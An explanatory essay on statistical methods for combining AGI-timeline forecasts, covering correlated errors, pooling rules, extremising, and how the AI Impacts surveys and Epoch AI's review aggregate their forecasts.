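Suppose the errors of eight forecasters each have a standard deviation of eight years, and any two have a correlation of 0.6. The variance of their average is then 64 × 0.65, or 41.6, so its standard deviation is 6.4 years. If the errors were independent, it would be 2.8 years. The eight forecasts are therefore worth about 1.5 independent ones, which is 8 divided by 1 + 7 × 0.6. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, a reader who overlooks the correlation will give an 80% interval of 3.6 years either side of the average, but such intervals will contain the true date only 43% of the time.

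The table gives the effective number for groups of different sizes.

| Correlation | 3 forecasts | 8 forecasts | 30 forecasts | 300 forecasts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for errors that follow a joint bell curve. They found that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low" and that the value of additional sources can fall quickly. In the example, adding a ninth forecaster like the other eight would reduce the standard deviation by about ten days.

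A ninth forecaster whose errors were less correlated with the others' would help much more. If she is as accurate as they are and her errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with theirs, giving her 36% of the weight reduces the combined standard deviation from 6.4 to 5.6 years. If her own standard deviation were 16 years, however, her best weight would be about 6%, and including her would reduce the combined figure by less than a month. The same trade-off between independence and accuracy applies to base-rate models.

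Forecasters' errors can be correlated because of unforeseen events as well as copying. A war over Taiwan or an unexpected discovery would change the true date and shift all the forecasters' errors in the same direction, even if they had never heard of each other. In the formula, c is the fraction of the error variance that the forecasters have in common, whatever its cause.

### What the spread can't reveal

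The gaps between the forecasts give no direct estimate of c, because a shared error moves every date by the same amount and leaves the gaps unchanged. On average, the sample variance of the n dates is s²(1 − c). Many combinations of s and c give the same value, as the next table shows for eight forecasts whose dates have a standard deviation of 5.1 years.

| Standard deviation of each forecaster's error | Correlation | Standard deviation of the average's error |
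|---|---|---|
| 5.1 years | 0 | 1.8 years |
| 8 years | 0.6 | 6.4 years |
| 16 years | 0.9 | 15.3 years |

Someone who sees only the eight dates can't tell these cases apart. Even AGI's arrival would barely help, because it would reveal only one value of the shared error, and estimating a correlation requires many. Forecasts on questions that resolve sooner can supply more values, but the correlation may be different for AGI dates.

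If the forecasters are calibrated, their own intervals give s, and s and the spread of their dates together give the correlation c. For the three August 2026 forecasts of the automated coder, this calculation on a logarithmic scale gives a correlation of roughly 0.85, so the three would count as about 1.1 independent forecasts. That is plausible for colleagues who use the same model, but the estimate comes from only three people with very unequal intervals, and it assumes that they are calibrated, which is what a reader would most like to check.

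A range for c is easier to defend than a single value. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, shows that a group of dependent experts provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, but that in some cases this number can only be bounded. For forecasters who share data, c is very unlikely to be negative. If it lies between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the average in the example lies between 2.8 and 8 years. A cautious planner can use the upper bound, which means treating the average as no more precise than a typical single forecast.

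Past errors on other questions suggest a narrower range for the correlation between forecasters' errors. Spiro measured a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of language models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.1, eight forecasts are equivalent to 4.7 independent ones, and their average has a standard deviation of 3.7 years. At 0.77, they are equivalent to 1.3, and the standard deviation is 7.2 years. A more exact figure for AGI dates would be hard to justify.

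### Four ways to combine two forecasts

So far, each forecast has been a single date. Combining full distributions requires a pooling rule, and each rule implies something about why the forecasters differ. Suppose Ines's forecast is a bell curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of three years, and Jonas's is centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of six. Real AGI forecasts have longer late tails, but bell curves make the rules easy to compare.

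| Rule | Mean and standard deviation | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities (linear pool) | 2037.5 ± 8.9 | 2027 to 2050 |
| Average the dates at each percentile | 2037.5 ± 4.5 | 2032 to 2043 |
| Equal-weight logarithmic pool | 2033 ± 3.8 | 2028 to 2038 |
| Treat them as independent evidence | 2033 ± 2.7 | 2030 to 2036 |

The linear pool suits a reader who thinks that either Ines or Jonas has the right picture of AI and gives each a 50% chance. Its variance is the average of the two forecasts' variances, 22.5, plus the variance of their means, 56.25. The pooled distribution has two humps, and its mean falls close to the lowest point between them.

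Averaging percentiles makes the pool's 10th percentile the average of Ines's and Jonas's 10th percentiles, and does the same for every other percentile. This method suits someone who thinks that both forecasts have the right general shape and that the truth lies between them.

A logarithmic pool multiplies Ines's and Jonas's curves, takes the square root at each date and rescales the result. Any date that either forecaster considers nearly impossible becomes nearly impossible in the pool. If their forecasts were identical, the pool would match them, so the rule treats the two forecasts as one forecast's worth of evidence.

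A reader who treats two forecasts as independent evidence multiplies their probability curves without taking the square root, as a geometric average would. Two identical forecasts then combine into a narrower one. The narrowing is correct if the forecasts' errors are independent, their stated widths are right and the reader had no prior view.

The last two rules are special cases of a rule that uses the effective number, m. With n equally wide forecasts, someone can raise each curve to the power m/n before multiplying them. This gives the logarithmic pool when m is 1 and the rule for independent evidence when m is n. With eight forecasts and a correlation of 0.6, each curve would get a power of about 0.19.

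Neither rule responds to the distance between the forecasts. If Jonas's forecast were centred on 2145, the logarithmic pool would give 2053 ± 3.8, a narrow interval around a date that both forecasters rule out. The linear pool's standard deviation would increase to 58 years, which at least shows that the forecasts conflict.

When the forecasts have different widths, correlation can move the best estimate outside the range between their dates. If Ines's and Jonas's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best combination ignores Jonas, because his date amounts to hers plus extra noise. If the correlation is 0.8, the best estimate is 2025, which is earlier than either date. Jonas then tends to make a larger version of Ines's error, so his later date is a sign that hers is already too late. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* also finds that the combined distribution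 is quite sensitive to dependence, and *Combining Overlapping Information* reports surprising effects when experts share information.

A reader shouldn't take 2025 seriously. With a correlation of 0.8, the gap between Ines and Jonas would have a standard deviation of four years, so a 15-year gap would almost never occur. Even if their errors were independent, a gap this large would occur only about 2.5% of the time. It is probable that at least one of their forecasts is too narrow or that they are forecasting different events. The linear pool is therefore safer for combining their forecasts, because the other three rules rely more heavily on the stated widths.

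### Calibrated forecasters and an underconfident pool

Averaging the distributions of calibrated forecasters, known as a linear pool, gives a distribution that is too wide unless the forecasters always agree. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proves this, and Ranjan and Gneiting published a version of the result for yes-or-no events in 2010.

The proof uses the percentile at which the true value falls in each forecast. If AGI arrives at the 30th percentile of one forecast and the 70th percentile of another, it arrives at the 50th percentile of their equal-weight pool, because the pool's cumulative probability at any date is the average of theirs. For a calibrated forecaster, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 over many questions. The average of two such percentiles varies less than either one, unless the two are always equal. True values therefore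 fall near the middle of the pool too often, and its 80% interval contains more than 80% of them.

The fault helps when the forecasters are overconfident. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, cites theoretical and empirical work by Hora showing that a linear pool can then be better calibrated than its members. Suppose two forecasters' errors have a standard deviation of six years and a correlation of 0.5. The next table shows roughly how often their 80% intervals contain the true date if they state the correct standard deviation, and if they state four years instead.

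| Stated standard deviation | Each forecaster's interval | Interval after averaging the probabilities | Interval after averaging the percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years (correct) | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| 4 years (too narrow) | 61% | 78% | 68% |

Averaging the probabilities (the linear pool) nearly calibrates the overconfident forecasts, while averaging the percentiles keeps the calibrated ones closer to calibrated. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) proves that when the individual forecasts are calibrated, averaging their percentiles also tends to produce an underconfident forecast, but usually one closer to calibrated than the linear pool.

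Krüger also calculates how underconfident the linear pool is. In the top row of the table, the forecasters' dates typically lie six years apart, which raises the pool's stated variance from 36 to 45. But averaging the dates also cancels some of their errors, which lowers the actual variance from 36 to 27. The stated variance is therefore 18 too high, twice the amount that the disagreement added. *Forecast combinations* therefore warns that a more diverse group can improve the average date while making the pooled distribution less reliable.

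These results also apply to AGI dates. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) uses the theorem for forecasts of the time until a weather event, and AGI forecasts have the same form. Meteorologists usually estimate the weights of the pool from past forecasts and outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan propose then reshaping the pooled curve, which can make it wider or narrower. Forecasters can't fit the weights or the reshaping for AGI because no AGI dates have resolved, so they have to judge whether the individual intervals are too narrow. Carlini's readers gave intervals that were much too narrow, and the AI Digest participants' intervals were about right for 2025, so the answer probably depends on who is forecasting.

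### Pushing a pool towards the extremes

Extremising is meant to correct an underconfident pooled probability by moving it further from 50%. Whether this helps depends on how much information the forecasters have in common.

Suppose two people start from a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, and each then sees evidence that raises their probability to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who knew both would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, or 84%. The average of the two forecasts, 70%, is too cautious because each person has only half the evidence. But if both saw the same METR chart, 70% is correct, and raising it to 84% would count the chart twice.

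Extremising to 84% improves the expected Brier score by about 0.02 if the forecasters had different evidence and worsens it by the same amount if they shared the same evidence. A reader who doesn't know which is true should choose a probability in between. Since so many AI forecasters use the same measurements, the right amount of extremising is probably small.

The right adjustment also depends on the starting point. Suppose the two people had started from 20% and independent evidence had raised each of them to 30%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would say 42%. Standard extremising moves probabilities away from 50%, so squaring the odds would lower their 30% to 16%, although both pieces of evidence point towards AGI. Past frequencies suggest a starting point for rain or elections, but forecasters disagree about the starting point for AGI by 2040, so it may not be clear whether to raise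 or lower their forecasts.

Extremising has a mixed record on AI questions. Metaculus's weighted forecast, which includes extremising, beat the plain crowd median only on yes-or-no questions. It also weights people by their track records, so the effect of extremising is hard to isolate.

### How the AI Impacts surveys combine their answers

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each researcher's three answers and then averages the curves, so its headline forecast is a linear pool. Adamczewski tested how much each step matters for the 2023 round.

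The curve fitting distorts some individual forecasts badly. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't generally pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. The pooled forecast hardly changed, though, when he used curves that match all three points exactly.

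The choice of average matters more. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. For a 10% chance of full automation of labour, the median answer was 40 years and the mean was about 508,000 years. With the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability 0%. Adamczewski had to cap extreme answers to use it, and the result then depended heavily on the cap. With caps at about 10% and 90%, it roughly matched the ordinary average of the probabilities.

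That leaves the average probability and the median probability for each year. The average gives more probability to the near future, and it has a long tail in later years because some respondents think HLMI is very far away. Adamczewski found that the median always produces a more concentrated forecast. He prefers the median mainly because it is mathematically convenient, since taking the median of the years gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

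| Pooled forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The theorem about linear pools assumes calibrated respondents, so it doesn't show that the survey's forecast is too wide. If the researchers are overconfident, averaging their forecasts may have widened the result by about the right amount.

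The formula for correlated errors shows why the survey's narrow confidence band is a poor guide to when HLMI will arrive. With a correlation of 0.3, the 1,714 answers would count as about 3.3 independent answers. Inviting more researchers would narrow the band but would hardly reduce an error that most of them share.

### What a median of medians discards

Many headlines report an even simpler summary, the median of the forecasters' median dates. A single forecaster who answers "a million years" can't distort it, but it discards everything about the individual forecasts except their midpoints.

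A group of people who share Anna's forecast would have the same median of medians as a group who share Boris's. The median of medians also ignores how late the later forecasts are. If three of seven forecasters changed their medians from 2060 to "never", it would stay the same.

Taking the median of probabilities for a fixed year keeps more information from each forecast, but it can still hide a minority view. If three forecasters give AGI by 2030 a 1% chance and two give it 40%, the median is 1% and the average is 17%. An official who reads only the median would miss that two of the five think AGI by 2030 is almost as likely as not.

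In Adamczewski's merged forecast from the AI Impacts data, the median probability that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 is 20%, but the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. He recommends publishing that range and giving at least two points on the pooled curve instead of a single date.

### Epoch AI's weighted review

Epoch AI's 2023 review divided ten forecasts into five based on models and five based on judgement. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and each judgement-based forecast by how likely it was to be well calibrated.

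Epoch AI combined five models with a linear pool. It reasoned that the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the sum, over the models, of the probability that a model's assumptions hold times the model's forecast probability under those assumptions. This is a good argument if exactly one of the five models is right. But several could be partly right, or all five could be wrong, and the weights assign no probability to an unknown sixth model.

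Epoch AI combined the judgement-based forecasts using the geometric mean of odds because it considered that the forecasters had already taken many kinds of evidence into account. The judgement-based median was 2045, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2107, while the model-based median was 2089, with an 80% interval from 2032 to 3022.

The difference between these results comes mostly from the forecasts, but the pooling rule also affects the width of the interval. For Ines and Jonas, the linear pool and the geometric mean of odds both give a median of 2035, but the linear pool's 80% interval runs from 2027 to 2050, while the geometric mean's runs from about 2031 to 2039. Epoch AI warns that the combined result for the models depends on the staff's weights and even more on the pooling rule.

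Staff members at the same organisation who had read the same five models weighted them very differently. One gave the biological anchors model 83% of the weight among models, and another gave it 14%. Applying each person's weights to the models' published probabilities gives roughly a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 for the first person and 16% for the second.

Unequal weights also reduce the effective number. If the weights w add up to 1, the effective number is

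1/(c + (1 − c)Σw²),

where Σw² is the sum of the squared weights. For Epoch AI's models, that sum is 0.36, so even with independent errors the five would count as only 2.8. With a correlation of 0.6 they would count as about 1.3. The judgement-based forecasts would count as 3.8 and 1.4.

Weighting forecasts by how much Epoch AI's staff trusted them doesn't correct for the overlap between the biological anchors model and Cotra's personal forecast, and staff who trusted one tended to trust the other. Krüger shows that equal weights are best when all forecasts are equally good and every pair differs by the same amount on average. When some forecasts are near copies, a reader should lower their combined weight, even if each is excellent. Epoch AI could also have asked its staff how likely each pair of forecasts was to be wrong for the same reason.

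Epoch AI says the weights are a rough guide to how much its staff trusted each source and don't necessarily reflect the staff's own timelines. Quoting 2089 or 2045 as the organisation's forecast would therefore be a mistake.

### Agreement isn't proof, and disagreement isn't ignorance

Agreement among forecasts is weaker evidence when they rely on the same model or data. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project agreed in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, but they shared a model and a key METR estimate. A similar date from someone who had used neither should raise confidence much more than another from the team.

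When forecasters are equally skilled, the group with more scattered dates has the more accurate average, so wide scatter alone doesn't show that forecasters know nothing. In the earlier example, eight forecasters have individual errors with a standard deviation of eight years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their dates have a standard deviation of about five years and their average is typically off by about 6.4 years. With no correlation, the standard deviation of their dates rises to eight years, but their average is typically off by only 2.8 years.

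Scatter can also come from poor forecasting or different targets, so it isn't valuable in itself. But a planner can still learn from forecasts that disagree. The typical LEAP expert gives about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039, while Ord gives transformative AI a little over 50%. If the two targets are close enough to combine, every weighted average of these forecasts lies between those figures. A planner who can't decide whom to believe would still have good reason to prepare for AGI in the 2030s, and equally good reason to plan for it taking much longer.
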